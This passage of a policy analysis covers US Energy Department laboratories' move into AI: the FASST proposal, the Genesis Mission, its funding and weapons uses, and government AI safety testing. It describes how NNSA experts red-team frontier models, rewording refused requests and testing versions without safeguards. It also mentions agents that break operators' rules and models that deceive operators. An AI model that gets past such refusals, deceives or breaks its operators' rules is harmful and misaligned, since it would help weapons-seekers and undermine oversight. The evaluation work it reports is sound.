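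The chip market has since tied supercomputing more closely to AI. AI companies now buy far more accelerators than the laboratories do, and chip designers devote more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic. Some newer chips have less capacity for high-precision arithmetic than their predecessors. The laboratories therefore have a practical reason to find uses for low-precision computing.

One such use is to train a neural network to replace a slow part of a simulation. To simulate fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility, a code must calculate how the hot metal around the fuel absorbs and emits x-rays. This depends on the states of electrons in the metal's atoms, and calculating it can take several tens of percent of the run time. Kluth and colleagues at Livermore (2020) ran the full atomic calculation under many different conditions and trained a network to reproduce its results.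 The network was about ten times faster than the full calculation, with good accuracy on the quantities they checked.

The gain for the whole simulation is smaller. Suppose a run takes 100 hours, of which the atomic calculation takes 50. A network ten times as fast cuts those 50 hours to 5, so the run takes 55. The rest of the run would still take 50 hours even if the network were instantaneous.

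Replacing the whole simulation saves much more time, but producing the training data first takes a lot of computing. In 2017 a Livermore team trained a machine-learning model on about 60,000 fusion simulations, which had taken about 39 million processor-hours on a Los Alamos supercomputer. Each simulation took about 650 processor-hours, whereas the trained model could estimate a result almost instantly. The team used the model to search for designs that would tolerate imperfections and found an oval implosion that physicists had not been looking for. They then checked the design with the full simulation code.

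Such a model cannot correct errors in the simulations it learned from, and it may fail badly outside the range they covered. Physicists can partly address this by training a network on many simulations and then adjusting it with data from a few real experiments. A Livermore group did this before the successful fusion shot of December 2022 and estimated a 74 percent chance of ignition, though one success is not enough to show that such estimates are reliable.

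The laboratories also had records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, decades of measurements from smaller experiments, and huge archives of simulations, none of which a company could obtain. The test records are few by the standards of machine learning, and the far more numerous simulations contain the errors of the codes that produced them. Using both requires weapons scientists who understand the data, so the laboratories have a stronger claim to this work than they had to many of their civilian projects.

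### The AI-for-science meetings

Between July and October 2019, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley each hosted a meeting on AI for science, and a fourth took place in Washington. More than 1,000 people took part. The same three science laboratories had held similar meetings in 2007 to build support for exascale computing. The 2019 meetings led to *AI for Science* (2020), a report by Rick Stevens of Argonne and colleagues from the three laboratories. It set out a research agenda for fields from materials to fusion, along with the software, data systems and computers they would need.

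An advisory panel to the Office of Science took up the idea in 2020 and recommended a ten-year AI-for-science initiative. Another panel was considering what should happen after the exascale project ended, including how to keep the people it had trained. The project's researchers, about 1,000 of them, would soon need other funding.

The weapons laboratories had a much larger part in the next round. In the summer of 2022, they and the three science laboratories organised workshops that led to *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. The report appeared in May 2023, in the exascale project's last full year. Its lead authors came from all six laboratories and included Stevens and Kothe, who was still directing the project.

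The 2023 report concentrated on six uses of AI:

- fast substitutes for simulations
- large models trained on scientific knowledge
- the design of materials and products from the properties people want
- the prediction and control of complex systems such as power grids
- robotic laboratories
- programming

The laboratories wanted DOE to develop these uses together and to invest in the computers, data and staff to support them. Nearly all six uses are mainly ways to speed up work, although better control of a power grid or reactor could also make the grid or reactor safer.

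Both reports addressed whether AI could be trusted. One of the 2020 report's sixteen main chapters covered the foundations of AI, including how to establish that a model is fit for its intended use, and chapters on particular sciences discussed uncertainty and the need to explain results. The 2023 report also called for research on validation and uncertainty, but it presented trust chiefly as something scientists would need before they could use AI. Its six headline uses did not include testing AI systems for safety as a goal in itself. Similarly, the original computing initiative specified the speed of its machines before it had a programme for checking their results.

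### A successor programme or the next step?

The technical explanation accounts well for the laboratories' early use of AI. Livermore and Oak Ridge chose graphics processors in 2014 because they needed fast simulations with affordable electricity bills. By 2017, years before exascale funding was due to end, physicists at Livermore were training models on simulations. They had slow codes, suitable chips and plenty of data, so they would very likely have tried machine learning even if nobody had planned a new programme.

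Technical change does less to explain why the laboratories sought a large, coordinated initiative, since individual teams could have added neural networks to their existing projects. Instead, the laboratories held the same kind of meetings that had preceded the exascale project, and some of the same people led the effort as that project was closing. *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Exascale Computing Project, presents the project's past work with chip companies as a benefit to AI as well as computing. The timing is circumstantial evidence that the laboratories were looking for a successor to the exascale project, because interest in AI was rising everywhere in the same years, but it fits that explanation better than a purely technical one.

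The pressure was greater at the science laboratories than at the weapons laboratories. NNSA planned to move its new codes and software into its permanent simulation programme when exascale funding ended, and stockpile stewardship would need that programme in any case. The Office of Science also had a continuing computing budget, but no yearly certification to guarantee demand for the work. The science laboratories led the 2019 meetings, and the weapons laboratories became equal partners only in 2022. Institutional interest therefore helps explain the campaign for a DOE-wide AI programme, but fear for survival is a poor explanation for why the weapons laboratories took part.

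## What are the laboratories asked to speed up with AI?

The laboratories' campaign for an AI programme led DOE to propose Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) in May 2024. Congress never passed the bill that would have authorised it. In November 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to start the Genesis Mission, which has a similar plan for data, computers and scientific models but requires much less work on whether AI systems are safe.

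### The proposal before Genesis

Under FASST, the Department of Energy (DOE) would prepare its scientific data for training AI, build more energy-efficient computers, develop safe and trustworthy models, and adapt those models to problems in science, energy and national security. The department promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

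The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill by Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, would have written this plan into law. It would have required DOE to plan the work in line with the laboratories' 2023 workshop report, so people at the laboratories had helped write the agenda that the bill would have paid them to carry out. Utility Dive put the funding at $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total, which is more than six times the cost of the exascale project excluding its computers. At least eight new centres at the laboratories would each have received $30 million a year or more.

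Safety had a substantial place in the bill. It required "alignment" research across DOE, which it defined as research that aims to make AI systems behave as humans intend. It also set up a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI. Officials would start by classifying those risks, from models that help people obtain nuclear weapons information to models that deceive their operators. But the part on "safe and trustworthy" models also covered building the best possible models for science and national security, so less of the work was surety than that part's title suggested.

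Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) listed trustworthy and secure AI as one of the initiative's several focuses, and noted that NNSA was already testing models for dangerous capabilities.

Rick Stevens of Argonne, who had helped lead the laboratories' workshop reports, was more interested in speed. In his slide presentation *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (Stevens, 2024), he complained that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks when it should have been investing in its advantages. He also argued that regulators would need experts independent of the AI companies, and that DOE could provide them. Knowledge of AI's dangers was therefore part of the case for funding DOE, though most of his slides were about scientific uses of AI.

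According to the U.S. Senate, an amended version of the bill reached the full Senate in November 2024. The bill never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024).

### What the Genesis order requires

The table compares the bill with President Trump's order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).

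| | FASST bill, 2024 | Genesis order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Start the programme within 180 days; speed up the safe use of AI | Use AI to speed up discovery; try to demonstrate a shared platform within 270 days |
| Security | Screen suppliers; keep classified models secure | Follow rules on secrecy, cybersecurity, suppliers and exports; vet users |
| Validation | Build facilities for testing AI; assemble testing and validation data | Track where data came from; review the standards that robotic laboratories would need |
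| Safety of AI systems | Research reliability and alignment; evaluate and reduce risks | No requirement |
| Reporting | A strategic plan with goals and resource needs | A yearly report on the platform, its users, results and partnerships |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year for five years | None |

The order is most specific about deadlines. It gave DOE 60 days to list at least 20 problems that AI might help solve, 90 to identify available computers, and 120 to choose the first datasets and models. DOE had 240 days to review which laboratories and factories could run AI-directed experiments or manufacturing.

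Outside researchers must pass "the highest standards of vetting" before they can use the platform, and DOE must apply uniform controls on access to data. Gil, the official in charge, said teams were also using AI to attack the platform and improve its defences, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

These measures protect data and machines from theft and misuse, but they would not detect a model's wrong prediction of an alloy's strength. The order lists AI agents that "evaluate experimental outcomes" among the platform's tools but does not require anyone to check their evaluations. The order does not use the word "safety", and the yearly report to the president need not mention errors or failures.

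The comparison is a little unfair to Genesis, because a bill can list everything its sponsors want, while an order directs officials who already have other duties. DOE also kept some of its safety work. The address of the web page that once described FASST now leads to DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?*, which has a short section on adversarial testing and facilities where developers can test AI tools.

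Gil has argued for checking AI's results. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) quotes an article in which he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler said that scientists should make their data, methods, code and outputs available for public scrutiny. This would be a good standard for open science, but weapons scientists cannot meet it because their data and codes are secret.

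Faster research can also be dangerous, for example if it helps someone make a pathogen. LawAI, a legal think tank, saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

After the change of president, the White House's order kept FASST's plans for data, computers, models and applications but left out its requirement to study the risks of AI. Since their 2020 report, the laboratories had been asking for most of what the order kept.

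### The platform and the challenges

Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former director of research at IBM, runs the mission. All seventeen DOE laboratories take part. The mission's main project is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect supercomputers, company clouds, scientific data, trained models and laboratory instruments.

Suppose chemists want a material that can extract a rare metal from ore. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, could search earlier experiments, propose candidates and simulate them on a supercomputer. A robotic laboratory could make the most promising candidates and measure how well they work. The agent would then learn from the measurements before proposing the next batch. In December 2025 Gil told the House science committee that DOE had already built some systems in which supercomputers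 conduct experiments and act on the results.

Gil admits that AI does not suit every problem. According to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026), he told staff at Brookhaven, a science laboratory in New York, that the best candidates were problems where a model keeps improving as it grows and gets more data. Some fields lack suitable data, and others may need methods that nobody has developed yet. He also said there was a "massive" gap between the computing power researchers could use and what the laboratories had, which is one reason for DOE's agreements with AI and computing companies.

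Brookhaven was using data from its particle accelerators to build a prototype of the platform. Its researchers had also trained a model of nuclear and particle physics on 300 petabytes of data from a large collider, which had just finished its last run. One of the collider's scientists said that Brookhaven was "definitely all in" on Genesis. The laboratory had another collider planned, so it was not struggling to survive, but AI gave its staff a new use for the old collider's data.

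Gil thought the exascale project had been too centred on DOE's computing office, with too little attention to what physicists, chemists and biologists would do with the machines. Genesis therefore begins with a list of scientific problems, called national challenges, on subjects including childhood cancer, electricity grids, microchips and nuclear weapon components. DOE published 26 in February 2026, and the list had grown to 33 by July, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of the additions were parts of existing challenges.

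### The awards and pledges

DOE announced the first awards, worth about $320 million, in December 2025, about two weeks after the order. Argonne received $30 million for a consortium that would build self-improving scientific models, and four laboratories shared $40 million for a cloud service to distribute models and data. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, found that DOE had first invited applications for some of the awards in 2024, so Genesis was at first partly a new name for work that DOE had already planned.

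In March 2026 DOE invited laboratories, universities and companies to compete for another $293 million. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the call drew about two and a half times the response of the next largest in DOE's history. DOE chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168, DOE laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and more safely and run them more cheaply.

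New awards brought the number of Genesis Mission projects to 297 in October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One of the new projects will build a digital replica of a private company's experimental fusion machine, and another will develop AI to design and run particle accelerators.

The sums in the table may overlap, so adding them together would be misleading.

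| Sum | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $320 million | December 2025 | First awards, mostly to DOE laboratories |
| $293 million | March 2026 | Open call for projects |
| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Pledges by federal agencies |
| $159 million | October 2026 | Twelve second-phase awards |
| $2.5 billion | By November 2026 | Contributions from industry, including computing and access to models |

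Some of the $5 billion is not yet assured, and the total gives little idea of what the weapons laboratories will receive, because much of the money will probably stay in the agencies' own programmes. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than fifteen agencies will contribute datasets and facilities as well as research funding. FedScoop reported that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, which would depend on Congress. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal sponsor of basic research at universities, promised more than $400 million for 20 test facilities and $100 million for preparing data.

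### What does it mean to double productivity?

The mission is supposed to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Gil applied the goal to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". Companies pay for most of that research, and DOE does not control it.

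Productivity usually means output divided by cost. American researchers' productivity would double if they produced twice as many useful results from the same trillion dollars, or the same results from half the money, though in the second case science would advance no faster. The White House promised in July to double research "output", which is a different goal and a harder one if budgets fall.

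Gil told the House committee that he would judge progress by the amount of computing power for AI, the size and quality of the datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. All four could improve without leading to more discoveries. The order's yearly report comes closer to measuring results, since it has to cover scientific advances, publications and prototypes. But AI also makes papers easier to write, so the number of publications may rise faster than knowledge does. Neither list includes a baseline for measuring a doubling.

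Gil also told the committee that AI models could be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. That may be true of a single calculation. But if calculations take one year of a three-year project, making them instantaneous still leaves two years of work, so the team completes projects only one and a half times as fast. To double the rate, AI would also have to speed up experiments, manufacturing or reviews, which helps explain why the order includes robotic laboratories and production tools.

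Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports more concrete targets, which are easier to check. Gil wanted quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years. If these targets were met, it would still be hard to tell how much AI had contributed. Private companies were working on fusion before Genesis began, for example, and one of them might have succeeded without it.

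### Weapon design and production

NNSA took up the new mission a week after the order, when it asked for ideas on "transformational AI capabilities for national security". The 2025 reconciliation act, a tax and spending law, had already given it $115 million outside its yearly appropriation to speed up its work with AI.

The plans predate Genesis. Stevens's 2024 slides include the aims of NNSA's simulation programme, which wanted to work with weapons designers, producers and analysts to apply AI. It also planned to share data securely between the laboratories and the production plants. It needed methods that could learn from limited data, often to stricter standards of accuracy than in industry or universities. The programme also considered advanced AI research necessary to attract and keep the best staff.

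Three of the challenges announced in July 2026 involve NNSA. The one most directly about weapons, shared with the Defense Department, is to "compress the design, testing, and certification" of conventional and nuclear weapon components. NNSA also wants AI to automate the testing and approval of new materials for the weapons complex. The third challenge is in nuclear forensics, where AI would help scientists trace nuclear material or explosion debris to its source. Being able to do this could deter a country from supplying a bomb to someone else.

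An engineer who designs a metal part chooses a shape, simulates how it behaves under stress, studies the result and tries again. AI agents could repeat these steps hundreds of times and give the engineer a few good candidates. The announcement pairs the agents with "validated modeling and simulation", but an agent searching for better designs could easily go outside the conditions in which engineers have checked their simulation codes.

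Certification needs the most care. AI agents could speed it up by running more of the calculations that show how a weapon's performance varies, which would give reviewers better evidence sooner. The wording of the challenge would also allow managers to save time by accepting less evidence.

New materials also revive the argument over whether to copy a warhead's original parts exactly. AI makes changes easier to propose and study, but the laboratories would still have no nuclear test to check them. But where an exact copy is impossible, faster testing of substitute materials would help with both surety and design.

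AI may help production as much as design, since a part designed in half the time still has to wait for a plant that can make it. The July challenge includes large metal castings and forgings. The order lists production plants among the mission's resources and calls for tools to support manufacturing with AI. Officials have said little publicly about how this would work in a nuclear weapons plant.

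Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 Genesis projects, in fields that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). That is few compared with the 278 that DOE selected in July, and the named fields are mostly about energy. These projects are a poor guide to how the weapons laboratories will use AI overall, because NNSA can pay for weapons work directly from its Weapons Activities budget, as it does for the computing contract with Amazon, and can keep much of that work secret.

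### Does Genesis take money from other research?

The order provided no money, so DOE had to rely on existing appropriations or ask Congress for more. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, credited the 2025 reconciliation act with "helping to kickstart Genesis". Besides NNSA's share, the act gave DOE $150 million towards self-improving scientific models, mainly to clean and prepare data.

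Critics complain that the administration is promoting AI for science while cutting science. At the December 2025 hearing, Deborah Ross, a Democrat on the committee, welcomed Genesis but said the administration had proposed a 7 percent cut to the Office of Science, cancelled billions of dollars in grants and fired leading scientists. El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026) reported in January that Congress had reversed much of the administration's proposals for science.

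The administration then proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in fiscal 2027, a cut about sixteen times the size of the $293 million Genesis call. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, made a similar comparison in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). He supported the call but did not think Genesis could substitute for the NSF's research. The critics are right about what the administration requested, though Congress has not always agreed to its requests.

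A more serious accusation is that Gil's office has been diverting money from other research to Genesis. Gil rejected reports of this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The December 2025 awards show that DOE put the Genesis name on programmes it had already planned, but renaming a programme does not take its money away. A physics group losing its funding so that DOE could pay for an AI project would be evidence of diversion.

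Research can also shift towards AI without any money moving between budgets. An office might keep its physics budget but prefer proposals that use AI, and physicists who have no use for AI would be less likely to get funding. Gil told FedScoop that DOE was not asking physicists to make AI their priority, only to take seriously what it could do for their field. The public evidence better supports the claim that DOE renamed existing work than the claim that it diverted money from other research. To settle the dispute, auditors would need to compare what Congress provided for each research programme with what DOE spent on it before and after Genesis began.

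Congress may limit the mission's spending. Both chambers rejected the administration's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at DOE, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November 2026 would instead cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, which would also limit how much they could take from other research. Gil says that a lack of funding is limiting the mission, and he wants both parties to support a law that would make it permanent, though a bipartisan bill for FASST failed.

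## What do the laboratories do to make AI safe and dependable?

Under Genesis, the laboratories use AI mainly to work faster. Weapons scientists also test whether commercial AI models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Engineers check the AI that the laboratories themselves use. The government has given most other testing of advanced AI to agencies outside DOE.

### Why only weapons experts can judge the answers

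"Frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time, learn from huge amounts of public text, which includes both sound nuclear physics and nonsense about bombs. If a company's safety staff ask their model about a problem in weapon design and get a detailed, confident reply, they cannot tell whether it is right. A correct reply could save a bomb-maker months of work, while a wrong one might waste their time.

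US law makes it hard for them to find out. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. A Livermore physicist who told an engineer without a security clearance that the model had got something right might be confirming a secret. A model might also combine public facts into something secret, so the testers need classified computers to record its answers. In the United States, most people with both the clearance and the knowledge work at the three weapons laboratories.

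A test generally starts when a company gives the experts access to its model on a secure system. They choose tasks that a country or terrorist group would have to complete to obtain a weapon. They question the model, follow up on its replies and reword requests that it refuses. They may also test a version without its usual safeguards, since an outsider could steal the model or bypass the safeguards. The experts judge whether each answer is correct and how much it adds to what a competent person could find without AI, then tell the company as much as secrecy rules allow.

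Deciding how much an answer adds to the danger is probably the hardest step. A terrorist group's main obstacle is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply, so a model that explains the physics well might add little danger. A government that already has the material and some engineers could gain more, especially from a model that can run calculations. A test made up only of questions and answers would miss that gain.

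### Who ordered the tests, and who pays

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed DOE to develop ways of testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. His national security memorandum of October 2024 directed NNSA to build a system for testing models quickly, using both automated tests and human questioners, and to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model. In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce to test AI for national security risks, with members from several agencies and ten DOE laboratories.

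President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office and then had officials review the policies that followed from it. He did not revoke the 2024 memorandum at that point, but its status and the taskforce's have been uncertain since.

NNSA evidently kept the task of testing AI models for nuclear knowledge after the change of president. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes plans to keep experts who can evaluate the radiological and nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications of frontier AI models", which is almost the same wording as the memorandum's.

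The money comes from NNSA's non-proliferation account, which is separate from Weapons Activities. Within that account, the Nuclear Threat Science programme leads NNSA's work on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The programme received $148.0 million in fiscal 2026, the same as the year before, and the administration requested $200.1 million for 2027, 35 percent more.

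The programme's main job is to understand and defeat terrorist bombs and stolen foreign weapons, and most of its work is not about AI. It also runs experiments on nuclear materials and assesses new types of reactor. The budget table has no separate line for testing AI models, so the public cannot tell even roughly how much the testing costs. The Department of Energy lists AI among the reasons for the increase. It wants more analysts to study how AI could weaken the rules that protect nuclear information, and what an adversary could do with AI and publicly available computer codes. But it also cites reactor reviews and research on weapon materials, and it expects the programme to grow by only 2 percent a year after 2027.

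### A filter for nuclear conversations

The best-documented product of this testing is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA and DOE laboratories built it with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic, NNSA began assessing the Claude models in April 2024, and its staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of them in a secure environment.

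NNSA could not give Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial test prompts from NNSA's examples, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

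Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73 percent of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones.

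Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of getting through 80 without an error. If users held 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten harmful ones, the company would have to sort through 3,000 false alarms at that rate to find nine or ten real cases.

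The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of its real traffic. During heavy news from the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about events there. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier caught some of the company's own testers, who were asking dangerous questions and did not know it was running. Anthropic said that the classifier worked well on real traffic but published no detection rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations it missed.

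The classifier is a clear example of surety because it controls who gets help from a model. It does not measure how much the model knows about weapons. NNSA spent a year testing that, and the findings are not public. A classifier on a company's servers also has no effect on models that people download and run themselves. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through an industry group, but adopting it is voluntary.

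NNSA is also a possible customer for the models it tests. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that NNSA had been working with Anthropic for more than a year on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. An agency that wants to use a model has a good reason to look for its faults first, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how NNSA balances the two.

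The laboratories' expertise is less unusual outside nuclear weapons. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether an AI model could help people carry out biology experiments. The laboratory's AI Risks Technical Assessment Group was to lead it. Universities and companies also employ many biologists who can judge such work, although some information about biological weapons is secret too.

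### Checking AI used in weapons work

A neural network that replaces a slow simulation adds its own error to the simulation's. The laboratories already had methods from their verification and validation work for judging the simulation's error.

In the invented example of the ageing primary, better data on old plutonium left a margin of 3 units and an uncertainty of 2, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose designers replace part of the simulation with a network whose answers can be off by another 0.5 units. In the worst case the errors add up to 2.5 units, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The network might still be worth using because it is fast enough for designers to try thousands of variations in materials and dimensions and find combinations they would have missed.

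Engineers also need to know whether the network's estimates of its error are accurate. A network may give a range with each prediction that is supposed to contain the true result 95 percent of the time. To check, engineers can run 200 new simulations and compare the results with the ranges. If only 170 results, or 85 percent, fall inside, the ranges are too narrow and engineers have to widen them. They can also train several networks separately and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. Agreement is less informative, since all the networks may have learned the same mistake from the same data. None of these checks covers an old weapon that has changed in ways the training data did not include.

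In 2007 Sandia engineers published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for deciding how far to trust a simulation. Reviewers score six aspects of the work from 0 to 3, including how well the simulation represents the physics, whether the code solves its equations correctly, how the results compare with experiments and how thoroughly the team has estimated uncertainty. A manager can then see, for example, that a simulation has a well-tested code but little experimental support.

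Some of this also applies to neural networks. Engineers can compare a network's predictions with experiments, as they do with a simulation's, although a network that passes a thousand comparisons may still give a strange result on the next one. Checking the code is harder. A programmer can test an ordinary physics code on a problem with a known exact solution, but a network has no written equations that it is supposed to solve.

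Language models are even harder to check. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Users can test a model's code in the usual way, but if the model summarises a report on a nuclear test from 1975, only someone who reads the report can tell what the summary left out.

Most of the assurance work on weapons AI probably takes place within the simulation and engineering programmes that use it, much of it in secret, so it is difficult to measure from outside. Only part of it counts as surety, because much of it is the ordinary checking of a design tool.

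### Test facilities for energy companies

The laboratories' more visible AI testing facilities serve the energy industry. Livermore built one, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, with DOE's office for energy cybersecurity, which announced it in April 2026. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, electricity companies, equipment makers and researchers can upload a model and attack it to see how easily someone could manipulate it or extract information from it.

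Suppose a grid operator is choosing between two models that predict electricity demand. Both are equally accurate in normal use, but small changes to a few sensor readings might make one badly wrong. The Livermore testbed would show this weakness and measure how much better the other model performed. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) says the testbed also estimates how likely a model is to behave unsafely or perform worse when part of a system fails. This surety work has a practical use because the operator can then buy the sturdier model.

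Sandia's related project, Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS), tests AI in simulated energy networks. The same DOE office works with Sandia on it and runs a wider programme called AI-FORTS. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes three aims for AI-FORTS: defending energy systems from attackers who use AI, using AI in that defence, and protecting the AI already in those systems. Only the third aim is clearly surety in the sense used here.

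Another of Sandia's projects in the programme uses AI to find cyberattacks, with a reported accuracy of 95 percent, and has cut the time needed to prepare the data from about two months to a few hours. This makes the electricity supply safer, but the work is mostly acceleration, because the AI is doing a security job faster. Counting everything that DOE describes as AI security would therefore exaggerate how much the laboratories test AI itself.

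The methods could be useful in weapons work, where staff also need to know whether someone could tamper with a model. But weapon designers have to worry about models failing even when nobody attacks them, which concerns electricity companies less than attackers and equipment failures do.

### Where the government tests AI now

The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. The centre reportedly has about $10 million a year and no permanent head, and has published no evaluations recently. Its staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story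 that describes concerns about the centre's independence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, predicts that Congress will ask what evaluations CAISSI is doing and how leadership and staff changes have affected it.

CAISSI is still active, and in October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. They include shutting down the unwanted behaviour and confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* names the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency unconnected to NNSA, as partners in this work. NIST also signed an agreement with DOE's Office of Science in August to work on AI under Genesis. The agreement gives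 NIST a formal link to the science laboratories but not to the weapons laboratories.

The most important new tests concern cyberattacks, and NSA leads them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out compulsory licences, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. Officials use classified tests to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the results determine whether the arrangement covers the model.

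The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the tests were badly designed, no independent expert would be able to notice. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to assess the tests and government agencies to keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take extra time and money, but says suitable centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

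The DOE laboratories are also research centres of this kind, but the Federation of American Scientists names four others as examples, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It chose ones that already work with the agencies responsible for the tests. It also argues that these centres have no stake in the outcome because they do not depend on money from AI companies. The DOE laboratories would find that harder to claim, because in December 2025 DOE signed Genesis agreements with 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, and it expects companies to contribute computing and access to their models.

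Outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement works. The White House finished the detailed framework for the tests by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though OpenAI's chief executive volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the range of models the framework covers among the points that were still unclear.

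A bill introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make reviews compulsory and extend them to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Companies would give NSA access to a model before releasing it, and NSA would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that companies would generally have to follow NSA's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. NSA would be in charge of the review but would presumably need help from the weapons laboratories to judge radiological dangers.

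### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would give the laboratories a more prominent role. It is a short policy proposal that names no author or sponsor and has no bill number. DOE's laboratories, NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies to check the safeguards, much as bank examiners do in banks. AI for high-risk military missions would need independent testing before use.

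The scale is modeled on DOE's system for nuclear facilities, which sorts them largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could spread. An AI model's danger is harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium, because it depends on what the model can do and can change when someone connects it to new software or removes its safeguards. Six months is a short time to work this out. The weapons laboratories could contribute most on nuclear dangers, where they already have a test method and the secret knowledge to apply it. They have no comparable advantage on loss of control.

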